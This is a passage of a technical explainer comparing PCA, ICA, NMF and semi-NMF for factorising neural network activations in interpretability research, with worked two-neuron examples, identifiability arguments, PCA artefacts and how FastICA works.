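# What PCA, ICA, NMF and semi-NMF each assume about neural network representations

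## Why a factorisation needs a constraint, and one data set factorised four ways

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) are statistical methods that write a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. All four are older than the large language models researchers now apply them to. PCA dates from papers by Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. ICA developed in the early 1990s. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces NMF to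 analytical chemistry, where Paatero and colleagues described it in 1994, and to a 1999 article in *Nature* in which Lee and Seung factorised photographs of faces into noses, ears and eyes. NMF requires both smaller tables to be non-negative, and semi-NMF, which Ding and colleagues published in 2010, requires this of only one.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, and it took up factorisation early. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. A network's internal numbers are hard to read one at a time, and researchers still hope that a factorisation might sort them into a short list of meaningful parts. Whether it does depends on both the network and the method. A factorisation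 has no single answer without a constraint, and PCA, ICA, NMF and semi-NMF each add a different constraint.

### Activations and the notation

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. These numbers are the network's activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron or, more neutrally, a coordinate. A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one list per token at every layer. An image network typically computes one list per position in the image.

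The activation site is where in the network the researcher records these lists. One common site is the residual stream, the running vector in a transformer to which every layer adds its output. Another is inside the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block that multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it to the stream. Researchers often record just after the nonlinear function. The site affects the choice of method, if only because some sites never produce negative numbers and others often do.

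Stack the recorded lists and the result is the activation matrix X, with n rows (tokens or image positions) and d columns (neurons or residual-stream coordinates). All four methods look for an approximation

X ≈ CD,

where C has n rows and k columns, and D has k rows and d columns. A row of D is a component, a direction in activation space. An entry of C is a coefficient, the amount of one component in one activation vector. So the formula claims that every recorded vector is, roughly, a sum of the same k components in varying amounts. Papers differ in their letters and often lay the matrices on their side, with one activation vector per column; here X ≈ CD holds throughout, whatever the cited work uses.

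A component is something that a method returns, whereas a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as the text being in French. Under Barez and colleagues' demanding definition, a feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and also be causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the feature changes how the network behaves. The factorisation X ≈ CD involves no causal test, so a component is at best a candidate for a feature.

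### Good reconstruction fixes a subspace and leaves the components open

Suppose that some C and D fit X well. Take any invertible k-by-k matrix R. Since R times its inverse R⁻¹ changes nothing,

CD = (CR)(R⁻¹D).

The new coefficients CR and the new components R⁻¹D have the same product as C and D, and therefore the same error on every activation vector. Each row of R⁻¹D is a linear combination of the rows of D, and vice versa, so the old and new components span the same subspace. Minimising reconstruction error can therefore identify that subspace, but not which set of components to use within it. Fu and colleagues give this identity as the reason a factorisation without constraints is never unique, and they describe constraints as removing possible choices of R.

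A factorisation can fit X with zero error and still reveal nothing about it. For example, if k equals d and D is invertible, we can set R = D. The new components are then the rows of the identity matrix, which are the individual neurons, and the new coefficients are X itself.

R is harmless if it only reorders the components, or if it stretches a component while shrinking its coefficients to match. No method can rule out these changes. A factorisation is identifiable when the data and the constraint determine it up to order and scale (and sign, where the constraint allows it). *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives essentially the same definition.

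A k-by-k matrix R has k² free entries, so, as *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) points out, at least k² conditions are necessary to determine it. PCA supplies exactly that many. Requiring the components to have length one and be at right angles to each other gives k(k+1)/2 equations, and requiring the coefficients to be uncorrelated gives the other k(k−1)/2. ICA first requires the coefficients to be uncorrelated and have variance one, which gives k(k+1)/2 equations and leaves a rotation for the independence condition to determine. This count doesn't apply to NMF and semi-NMF, because their conditions are inequalities. Inequalities restrict R to a region, which may be a single point (up to order and scale) or may be large, depending on the data.

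*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real activations. The researchers studied networks that Apple had trained on pulse and motion signals from wearable devices. Each network described a participant by 256 numbers, and the researchers factorised these vectors with PCA, ICA and NMF, using 256 components each time. They then compared a pulse network with a motion network in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which searches for the linear maps that bring two sets of coefficients into the closest agreement. All the methods gave nearly the same curve, with correlations of about 0.99 for the best-matched coordinates, because a free linear map can absorb any R. The second comparison paired components one to one, with no linear map to absorb R, and the methods gave different results. On a summary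 of the matched correlations, NMF scored 0.39 and ICA 0.21, while the raw coordinates, with no factorisation, scored about 0.32. The near-perfect agreement under canonical correlation analysis is therefore a finding about subspaces, and isn't evidence for the components of any one method.

In image networks, reconstruction error is just as poor a guide to how much two factorisations differ. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) applied PCA and NMF to the last layer before the output of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten classes. PCA's relative error was lower in all three, as it must be in theory, but only by 0.02 or 0.03 (0.54 against 0.57 in one network, 0.73 against 0.75 in another). Yet NMF left between 44% and 68% of its coefficients at zero, depending on the network,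 while PCA left none at zero.

### The four constraints in one table

Fel and colleagues write several methods as one least-squares problem with different constraints, and the four methods here can be written the same way. The last column of the table shows how to compute the coefficients for a new activation vector x once D is known.

| Method | Condition on coefficients C | Condition on components D | Requirement on X | Coefficients for a new x |
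|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, in order of decreasing variance | Length one, at right angles to each other | Centred (column means subtracted) | Project x on the components |
| ICA | Statistically independent; at most one Gaussian | Linearly independent, otherwise free | Centred | Project x on separate reading directions |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | No negative entries | Solve a non-negative least-squares problem |
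| Semi-NMF | No negative entries | Either sign | Either sign | Solve a non-negative least-squares problem |

Part of PCA's condition concerns the geometry of D, whose features must be at right angles to each other. ICA's condition is on how often features occur together, not on geometry. NMF and semi-NMF restrict signs. NMF assumes that parts add up and never cancel, while semi-NMF assumes that each part is either absent or present in a positive amount.

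Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. If it is true, PCA and standard ICA cannot recover every feature, because neither can return more than d components. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since it is only one possible cause of the many neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. The hypothesis inspired the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active components out of a large dictionary, usually several times larger than d. Standard SAE training penalises the reconstruction error plus the sum of the coefficients, and keeps each component at length one. This report uses the SAE only as a baseline.

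### Two neurons, two features

A small example that can be worked by hand shows what each constraint does. Suppose two neurons in a network together represent two features of a text, whether it is in French and whether it is a question. French adds (1, 0) to the activations and a question adds (1, 1), so neuron 1 responds to both features and neuron 2 only to questions. An English statement has neither feature and leaves the activations at zero. Each feature has value 1 when present, and is present independently with probability 0.1. Only four activation vectors can occur. The table lists them with the coefficients that four exact factorisations assign, and the derivations follow.

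| Text | Activations | Probability | PCA | ICA | NMF, one solution | Semi-NMF, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | 0.81 | −0.22, 0.02 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French statement | (1, 0) | 0.09 | 0.63, −0.51 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| English question | (1, 1) | 0.09 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| French question | (2, 1) | 0.01 | 2.00, −0.18 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

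**PCA.** A variable that is on (1) with probability 0.1 and off (0) otherwise has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Neuron 1 is the sum of the two features and neuron 2 is the question feature alone, so the covariance matrix is 0.09 times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). That matrix has eigenvalues 2.618 and 0.382. The components are its eigenvectors: (0.851, 0.526), which accounts for 87.3% of the variance (2.618/3), and (−0.526, 0.851), which accounts for the rest.

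Neither principal component matches a feature direction. The leading component lies at 32 degrees, between the French direction at 0 and the question direction at 45. PCA cannot recover both directions because they are 45 degrees apart and its components are always perpendicular. The coefficients are uncorrelated, as PCA guarantees, but far from independent. For example, if a text's coefficient on the second component is 0.35, its coefficient on the leading one must be 1.15.

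Fel and colleagues warn that PCA can also reconstruct activations that the network could never produce, such as negative values at a site that allows none. This happens even in our data set when we keep only the leading component. PCA then reconstructs the English statement as (0.011, −0.017), although its true value is (0, 0).

**ICA.** The French and question features meet ICA's assumptions because they are independent by construction and far from Gaussian. ICA therefore recovers both, as the components (1, 0) and (1, 1), up to order, sign and scale. Each feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, so software that fixes the variance of every coefficient at one would print (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.3), or their negatives. The table shows the coefficients with their original scale and mean restored.

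The search works because mixtures are closer to Gaussian than the features they combine. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable with heavy tails. An on-off variable with probability 0.1 has an excess kurtosis of 5.11. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the fourth cumulant (excess kurtosis times the squared variance) of a weighted sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants, each multiplied by the fourth power of its weight. This gives an excess kurtosis of 3.07 for both PCA coefficients and 2.56 for an equal blend of the features. A search for uncorrelated projections with the highest excess kurtosis therefore finds the true features rather than PCA's solution.

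ICA computes each coefficient by projecting the activation vector x on a reading direction. Neuron 2 responds only to the question feature, so its activation is the question coefficient, and the reading direction is (0, 1). Subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's removes the question feature's contribution and leaves the French coefficient, so the reading direction for French is (1, −1). The writing directions, which the coefficients multiply when ICA reconstructs x, are (1, 1) for the question feature and (1, 0) for French.

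Confusing reading directions with writing directions leads to errors. Someone who projects on the French writing direction (1, 0) gets 1 instead of 0 for an English question. Someone who adds the French reading direction (1, −1) to an English statement to make it look French changes the French coefficient by 2 instead of 1 and pushes the question coefficient to −1, a value that no text in the data has. Each feature's reading direction must be perpendicular to the other's writing direction, or the other feature would affect the measurement. When the writing directions are perpendicular to each other and of length one, they are also the reading directions. PCA requires perpendicular components, so the distinction never arises there. According to Katuwal and colleagues, PCA uses one matrix for both reading and writing, ICA generally uses two, and NMF has no linear reading direction, because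 the non-negativity condition makes each coefficient a nonlinear function of the vector.

**NMF.** Non-negative combinations of two components produce exactly the vectors in the wedge between them. An exact fit with k = 2 therefore needs a wedge that contains all four activation vectors, and NMF also requires both edges of the wedge to have non-negative entries. The vector (1, 0) lies on the boundary of the non-negative region, so a permitted wedge can contain it only as an edge. NMF must therefore return (1, 0), the French feature, as one of its components.

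The other edge has room to move. It can point anywhere from (1, 1) round to (0, 1), in other words along (t, 1) for any t between 0 and 1, and the English question then splits up as

(1, 1) = (1 − t) × (1, 0) + 1 × (t, 1).

With t = 1, the component is the question feature, and the French coefficient of an English question is correctly 0. With t = 0.5, that coefficient is 0.5, so English questions register as half French. With t = 0, the components are the individual neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every English question registers as fully French. This is the solution in the table. The error is zero in all three cases, so which solution a program returns depends on its starting values or on an additional preference that the user may not know about. A preference for the narrowest wedge would select t = 1 and the true features, but non-negativity alone does not impose that preference.

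**Semi-NMF** still requires non-negative coefficients, so the wedge picture still applies. But the wedge's edges may now point in any direction, as long as one lies at or below (1, 0), the other lies at or above (1, 1), and the angle between them is less than a half-turn. For example, the components (1, −1) and (0, 1) are allowed. With these, a French statement is one unit of each component, and an English question is one unit of (1, −1) plus two of (0, 1). Both coefficients are positive for every text except an English statement, so neither component singles out either feature. Semi-NMF therefore need not return even the French feature, which NMF had to return.

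The vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) also happen to be ICA's reading directions. ICA projects the data onto them, whereas here they are weighted by the coefficients and summed to reconstruct the data. When a paper lists vectors, readers need to know which of these roles they play.

### When one feature occurs only with another

The example so far has suited ICA because the features were independent, but features in language often aren't. In the next example, the network and the two directions are the same, but questions occur only in French. A text is in French with probability 0.2, and a French text is a question with probability 0.5. Without English questions, the data are (0, 0) with probability 0.8, (1, 0) with probability 0.1 and (2, 1) with probability 0.1.

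The French feature has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the question feature 0.3. Both are present together with probability 0.1, so their covariance is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 and their correlation is 0.08/0.12, or 0.67. Independent variables have a correlation of zero. ICA algorithms commonly impose zero correlation from the start, and those that do cannot recover both true features, however much data they get. An ICA that maximises total excess kurtosis returns, up to scale, (1, −0.06) and (1.94, 1). The larger vector is close to (2, 1), the activation of a French question. ICA has found a real pattern in the texts, since French statements and French questions are nearly uncorrelated categories, but it has found this instead of the question feature.

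The preference for a narrow wedge, which worked for NMF above, now fails too. The narrowest wedge around the data has edges (1, 0) and (2, 1), so one component is the composite "French question" and neither represents questions alone. The true pair still fits exactly, because (2, 1) = (1, 0) + (1, 1), but it spans a wider wedge than the data require. PCA's leading component also shifts towards the composite. It becomes (0.918, 0.397), with 96.7% of the variance, and is almost parallel to (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.998.

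Sparsity does not solve this problem. With components of length one, the standard SAE penalty on a French question is 1 + √2 = 2.41 with the true features and √5 = 2.24 with the composite, so an SAE restricted to two components would also have a lower penalty with the composite. The French component would then be inactive on French questions. Barez and colleagues list this as a known failure of SAEs called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one already includes its direction.

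The composite is not a mistake of the algorithms, because a different network could produce exactly the same matrix X on these texts. That network represents "French statement" as (1, 0) and "French question" as (2, 1), and does not represent questions separately. No factorisation of X can tell the two networks apart, with any constraint and any amount of data of this kind. An experiment might distinguish them by adding (1, 1) to the activations of an English statement and checking whether the network starts to treat it as a question.

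## PCA: orthogonal components ordered by variance

PCA with k components fits a centred data set at least as closely as any other k-component factorisation, but it recovered neither feature in the two-neuron example. Both results follow from how PCA works.

### The procedure and the Eckart–Young theorem

PCA begins by centring X, so that every neuron averages zero over the data. The covariance matrix is then S = XᵀX/n, a d × d matrix with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The variance of the data along a unit row vector v is vSvᵀ. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components.

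These directions are the eigenvectors of S, which satisfy vS = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The user keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of D and computes the coefficients as C = XDᵀ. To reconstruct the data, the user adds the column means back to CD. Most software computes the same components with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

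No matrix of rank k or lower approximates the centred X with less total squared error than this reconstruction (the Eckart–Young theorem). Its error is n times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. A product CD with k components has rank at most k, so ICA, NMF and semi-NMF can at best equal PCA's error.

As with any factorisation, a good fit determines only the subspace, not the directions within it. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, illustrate this with a linear autoencoder, a network that multiplies each activation vector by a matrix to get k numbers, then multiplies those numbers by the matrix's transpose to reconstruct the vector. Training it to minimise squared error finds the PCA subspace, but any k perpendicular, unit-length directions in that subspace give the same loss. Picking out the eigenvectors requires the further condition that the components are ordered by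 variance.

Squared error also doesn't measure how reconstruction affects later layers. These layers may depend heavily on a low-variance direction, so a reconstruction that omits it can have a tiny error and still change the network's output.

### What it takes to read a component as a feature

Interpreting PCA components as features requires stronger assumptions than using them to compress X. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) lists three assumptions behind the method: that a linear change of basis is enough, that large variance indicates important structure, and that the components are orthogonal. It calls the second assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. Treating the components of neural network activations as features also assumes that the features differ in variance and that there are no more than d of them.

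Variance is a questionable measure of importance because it depends on how often a feature occurs. A feature that is present with probability p and adds a vector of length a contributes a²p(1 − p) to the variance. A feature present in one token in 10,000 needs a vector 50 times as long to contribute as much as a feature present in half of all tokens. A feature that is always present contributes nothing. In an example from Fel and colleagues, every picture of a dog shows the head, so PCA on those pictures may leave the head out even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

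They also doubt that orthogonality suits the last layers of a classifier when the data come from a single class. These networks group images of the same class into a cluster, and nothing suggests that the variation within the cluster runs along perpendicular directions. They think the constraint may be more useful when the data include all classes.

Because PCA returns at most d components, it can leave some features out, and the components it does return can be arbitrary. Suppose that two neurons represent three uncorrelated features with equal variance, along directions 120 degrees apart. PCA can return only two components. The variances of the three features add up to the same total in every direction of the plane, so no direction has the greatest variance, and any perpendicular pair of components fits the data equally well.

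### Equal variances leave a free rotation

The same thing happens whenever two eigenvalues are equal, with or without superposition. If v and w are perpendicular eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue λ, then

(av + bw)S = λ(av + bw)

for any a and b, so every direction in their plane is an eigenvector too. Kanavati and colleagues distinguish three cases for features that really are perpendicular and independent. If all variances differ, PCA identifies every feature up to sign. If some are equal, it identifies the others and returns an arbitrary rotation within each group of equals. If all are equal, it identifies nothing.

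Exact ties in variance rarely occur in real activations, but near ties make the component directions almost as unreliable. If two independent, perpendicular features have sample variances of 1.02 and 1.00, a sample of 10,000 tokens will typically show a chance covariance of about 0.01 between them. This covariance rotates the components away from the features by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/(1.02 − 1.00) = 1, so θ is 22.5 degrees. With variances of 2 and 1, the same covariance rotates them by only 0.6 degrees. It is therefore worth checking the gaps between eigenvalues before interpreting a component.

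Rerunning PCA on the same data won't reveal that components with nearly equal eigenvalues are arbitrarily rotated. Kanavati and colleagues note that an SVD solver may return the same rotation every time, since the eigenvalues are never exactly equal. Running PCA on a new sample is more informative. When Fel and colleagues ran it on different subsets of 1,000 images, the components agreed poorly across subsets. Nearly equal eigenvalues are a plausible cause, though some of the disagreement could be harmless if their score counts a flipped sign as a difference.

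### Only means and covariances matter

After centring, PCA uses only the covariance matrix S. Two data sets with the same S have the same components, however different they are otherwise. If we replaced the activations with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix, PCA would return the same directions and variances, even though the noise contains no on-off features. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three clouds of points in the plane with identical principal components. One is a single Gaussian, another combines several Gaussians, and the third traces the outline of a dinosaur.

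PCA uses only the mean and covariance of the data. These describe a Gaussian completely, but they can miss much of the structure in activations, such as the heavy tails that let ICA recover both features in the two-neuron example.

Kanavati and colleagues use simple shapes to explain when this matters. If the data fill a rectangle tilted at an unknown angle, PCA finds the axes because the long side has more variance than the short side. If the data fill a square, the variance is the same in every direction and PCA fails, but ICA, which looks for independent coefficients, still finds the sides. Neither method can find the true directions in a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same from every angle. PCA has the advantage over ICA only when the cloud is Gaussian and elongated. PCA can then identify the true directions if they are perpendicular and their variances differ, whereas ICA cannot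 separate Gaussian variables.

The paper puts the methods into one formula, in which the coefficients are

C = XWΣ⁻¹V.

Here the columns of W are PCA's components, Σ is a diagonal matrix of the standard deviations along them, and V is a second rotation. PCA uses W to compute the coefficients, and often Σ⁻¹ to scale each one to variance one. After this scaling, the covariance matrix is the identity whatever V is, and ICA chooses the V that makes the coefficients as independent as possible. Because Σ stretches the space between the two rotations, ICA's directions need not be perpendicular.

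Nonlinear PCA lies between the two. It puts a function such as tanh in the middle of the linear autoencoder described above, so that the loss depends on more than covariances. Older versions work only on data already scaled to variance one, where they find V. Kanavati and colleagues divide by the standard deviations before the function, multiply by them afterwards, and train only through the encoding step. Their version can find W directly, even within groups of equal variance, as long as the coefficients aren't Gaussian. This removes the free rotation, but the components are still perpendicular and ordered by variance, so the method would still miss two features 45 degrees apart.

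### Why later components are contrasts

The first principal component is often simple, while later ones are often combinations that are hard to label, such as a contrast between legal and medical texts on one side and sport on the other. Orthogonality explains much of this. If all neurons are positively correlated, the first component's entries all have the same sign (by the Perron–Frobenius theorem). Every later component must be orthogonal to the first, so the products of their corresponding entries must sum to zero, which requires the later component to have both positive and negative entries.

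Contrasts appear even when the features themselves are perpendicular. Suppose that a network has one neuron for law, one for medicine and one for sport, and that every text has exactly one topic, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The matching neuron has activation 1 and the others 0. There are as many neurons as features, and the three variances differ (0.25, 0.21 and 0.16). PCA nevertheless returns

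- (0.78, −0.60, −0.19), with 63% of the variance, and
- (0.24, 0.56, −0.80), with the remaining 37%.

The first component contrasts law with the other two topics, and the second contrasts sport with the other two. This happens because the topics exclude each other and so are negatively correlated, while PCA's coefficients must be uncorrelated. PCA finds features only if they are both orthogonal and uncorrelated, but many groups of features in language, such as topics, languages and parts of speech, exclude each other in the same way.

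Labelling a PCA component requires reading the texts at both ends. The common method of reading only the texts with the highest coefficients can mislead when the component is a contrast. On the second component above, medical texts have the highest coefficient, 0.43 after centring, so this method would give the label "medicine", even though sport texts have a coefficient of larger magnitude, −0.92.

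### Artefacts: means, outliers and waves

Some components reflect the way a researcher collected or prepared the data. The simplest case is when the researcher forgets to centre the data. XᵀX/n then equals the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the mean vector, and this second term can be much larger than the first. For example, if 1,000 uncorrelated neurons each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first component points along the mean and accounts for about half of the total sum of squares. Such a component can be recognised by a cosine near one with the mean vector and by coefficients that have the same sign for almost every token.

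PCA is sensitive to outliers even after centring, because variance squares distances. In a sample of 10,000 tokens where an ordinary direction has variance 1, a single vector 300 standard deviations from the mean adds 300²/10,000 = 9 to the variance along its direction. PCA will probably give that vector its own component. Such a component can be recognised by its coefficients, which are close to zero for nearly all tokens and enormous for a few. Outliers are a practical concern in transformers, whose representations often have a few coordinates with very large values.

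PCA can produce waves from data with no structure except continuity, and these waves are easy to mistake for a discovery. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied random walks, in which each vector is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that when the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the coefficients on the kth component trace a cosine with k half-periods from the start of the walk to the end. That component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A plot of the second coefficient against the first shows a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Anyone who expects noise to spread its variance evenly over the components would mistake this for a simple, low-dimensional process.

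The cosines arise because the similarity of two rows depends mainly on how far apart they are in the sequence. Matrices with this regularity have waves as their eigenvectors, whatever the distribution of the random steps. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) reports a related result for physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid, where the eigenvalues correspond to a discrete Fourier transform of the data. In that case the columns of X correspond to points on the grid, so the waves appear in the components rather than the coefficients.

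Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) brought the problem to neuroscience. As Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on it, smooth signals produce oscillating components, and so do copies of one brief signal that start at slightly different times. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the second case. Let every neuron i respond with the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then its response is approximately

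aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA finds one component that follows the bump and another that follows its slope, and the second looks like a separate process although the neurons share a single signal.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied network parameters during training, where people had already been plotting such curves. In the middle of training, the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, strongly resembled a random walk, with a steady drift adding variance to the first component. The same mathematics applies to activations if the rows change gradually. If X holds the tokens of one long document and part of the residual stream drifts with position, we should expect waves. The drift may well be real, and even useful to the network, but its division into a first, second and third wave has no meaning of its own.

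PCA ignores row order, so shuffling the rows hides the waves in a plot but doesn't remove them. Taking rows that are further apart can help. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added a pull towards the origin, so that the walk's position depended less and less on its earlier positions. Over 1,000 steps, a pull of 0.0001 per step left the curves almost identical to those of a free walk, while a pull of 0.1 made them unrecognisable. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents should also reduce the waves, except those caused by drift that all the documents share.

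### Where PCA works well

PCA is the natural choice for compression. It needs no starting values and no tuning beyond the number of components, k, and it finds the global optimum, which NMF algorithms generally cannot guarantee. The solutions are also nested, so the best five components include the best four, and a user can compute them once and choose k afterwards. Computing the covariance matrix takes only one pass over the data, so the number of tokens is rarely an obstacle.

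Principal components are less convincing as features in their own right. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared an SAE with baseline methods on MLP activations from Google's Gemma-2 models, and found ICA the strongest baseline, ahead of PCA. But PCA can also be used to find a subspace that holds most of the variance, leaving another method to choose directions within it. ICA usually begins this way. PCA doesn't fix the rotation among components with equal variance, but this does no harm here as long as the cut-off at k doesn't split a group of such components, because the second method chooses its own rotation.

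The number of components kept, k, still matters because a method applied after PCA cannot recover what PCA discarded. Even if PCA keeps 99% of the variance, a feature present in one token in 10,000 may lie entirely in the discarded 1%.

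## ICA: independent, non-Gaussian coefficients

PCA makes coefficients uncorrelated, whereas ICA requires them to be independent, which is a stronger condition. Two coefficients are independent if their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, so the value of one carries no information about the other.

### The model and its identifiability theorem

ICA models the centred activation matrix as an exact product X = CD, in which each column of C contains samples of one of k independent random variables, called sources. Yuan (2009), in *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, lists the usual conditions: the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are as many sources as measured variables, which here are neurons. There can also be fewer sources than neurons, because PCA can first reduce the data to k dimensions.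 Under these conditions, the distribution of the data determines the components up to order, sign and scale. Pierre Comon proved this in 1994, and Hyvärinen and Oja made it widely known.

The proof is short if the data are white, meaning that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Any two sets of uncorrelated, unit-variance coefficients for such data differ only by a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so ICA can fail only by returning a rotation that mixes the sources. Darmois and Skitovich showed in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. So if ICA returns independent coefficients, each non-Gaussian source appears in only one of them. If at most one source is Gaussian, at least k − 1 sources each have a separate coefficient, and the last source can only appear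 in the remaining one.

ICA cannot separate two or more Gaussian sources from each other, as with the round Gaussian cloud earlier. The density of white Gaussian data is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + … + zₖ²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation gives independent coefficients. If the data also has non-Gaussian sources, ICA can still recover them, but its components within the Gaussian part are arbitrary. A program asked for 500 components returns 500, without warning that some may be arbitrary. This could matter for neural networks, because sums of many weak, independent influences tend towards a Gaussian. If part of the residual stream is such a sum, ICA's components for that part are meaningless.

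### How FastICA works

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja published in 1997, is the algorithm that most interpretability work uses. It begins by centring the data and whitening them with PCA:

Z = XWΣ⁻¹,

where W holds PCA's components and Σ their standard deviations, as before. It then searches for the rotation V that makes the columns of C = ZV as non-Gaussian as possible.

The version based on kurtosis shows how the search works. Let z be a row of Z and v a column of V, so that zv is a coefficient. Each iteration replaces v with

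(average over tokens of zᵀ(zv)³) − 3v

and rescales the result to length one. The cube gives most weight to tokens with large coefficients, and these tokens pull v towards themselves. In Gaussian data the average is exactly 3v, so the subtraction leaves nothing and the algorithm has no direction to follow. In other data, the pull that remains comes from the non-Gaussian part. The parallel version of FastICA updates all k columns together and then makes them perpendicular again, because otherwise several could settle on the same source. It stops when the columns no longer turn. Near a solution this takes few iterations: Yuan's analysis with Oja found that the error is roughly squared at each step for a general measure of non-Gaussianity, and cubed for kurtosis.

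Cubing also lets a handful of extreme tokens dominate. Many programs therefore replace the cube with tanh, which corresponds to measuring non-Gaussianity by the average of log cosh(zv). Log cosh grows quadratically near zero but only linearly further out.

The components, or writing directions, are the rows of D = VᵀΣWᵀ. If we multiply the factors together, V and Σ cancel:

CD = XWΣ⁻¹V VᵀΣWᵀ = XWWᵀ.

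This is the same reconstruction PCA gives, so ICA with k components has exactly the same error as PCA with k components. A good fit is not evidence for one over the other.

Whitening stretches a direction with standard deviation 0.01 by a factor of 100, so that it counts as much as any other direction. This helps ICA find rare features that contribute little variance, but it amplifies noise just as much. Yuan warns that ICA may therefore give poor results on the full set of dimensions, and advises reducing the dimensions first. The choice of k then affects every component, because the rotation mixes all the directions that PCA kept. The 100 components from one run may not be among the 200 from another. The components also have no natural order, because all the coefficients have variance one.

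### Features that a kurtosis search misses

The theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, while an algorithm needs sources that are non-Gaussian by its own measure. An on-off feature that is present with probability p has excess kurtosis

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The excess kurtosis of a binary feature is 995 if the feature is present in one token in a thousand and 95 if it is present in one in a hundred. It reaches zero when the feature is present in 21% of tokens, falls to −2 at 50%, and rises back to zero at 79%.

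A feature that is either on or off and is present in 21% of tokens is far from Gaussian, but its excess kurtosis is zero, so a search based on kurtosis cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian. If there is just one such feature, ICA can still find it as the direction left over after finding the others. If there are two, every linear combination of them also has zero excess kurtosis, because fourth cumulants add, and the algorithm returns an arbitrary rotation of the pair. Log cosh has the same problem with on-off features present in near 23% of tokens. Skewness would separate on-off features at these frequencies easily (it is 1.41 at 21%), but it fails for symmetric features.

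Standard FastICA is therefore safest to use for rare features. A common property, such as a token being a noun, might well fall in the range where FastICA performs badly.

### Independence or sparsity?

ICA often works on data whose sources are plainly not independent, and brain imaging researchers have argued about why. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues studied its use on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records blood flow in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels, as a proxy for activity. Voxels correspond to tokens in the activation matrix, and each source is a map of the brain. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), they concluded that FastICA and Infomax, the two most common ICA algorithms in the field, succeed because they handle sparse sources well, not because the sources are independent.

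Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which people looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. The categories activate heavily overlapping regions, so independence is implausible. On the original recordings, FastICA and Infomax both merged the eight patterns into a single component for looking at pictures. When the researchers rearranged the recordings so that each data set contained only one category, matching components across two halves of the data identified the category with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for Infomax, compared with 96% for a conventional analysis.

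Daubechies and colleagues also simulated pairs of maps, each with a box of active voxels on a quieter background. Both algorithms separated maps with small boxes, even when the maps were somewhat dependent, but failed with medium and large boxes, even when the maps were independent.

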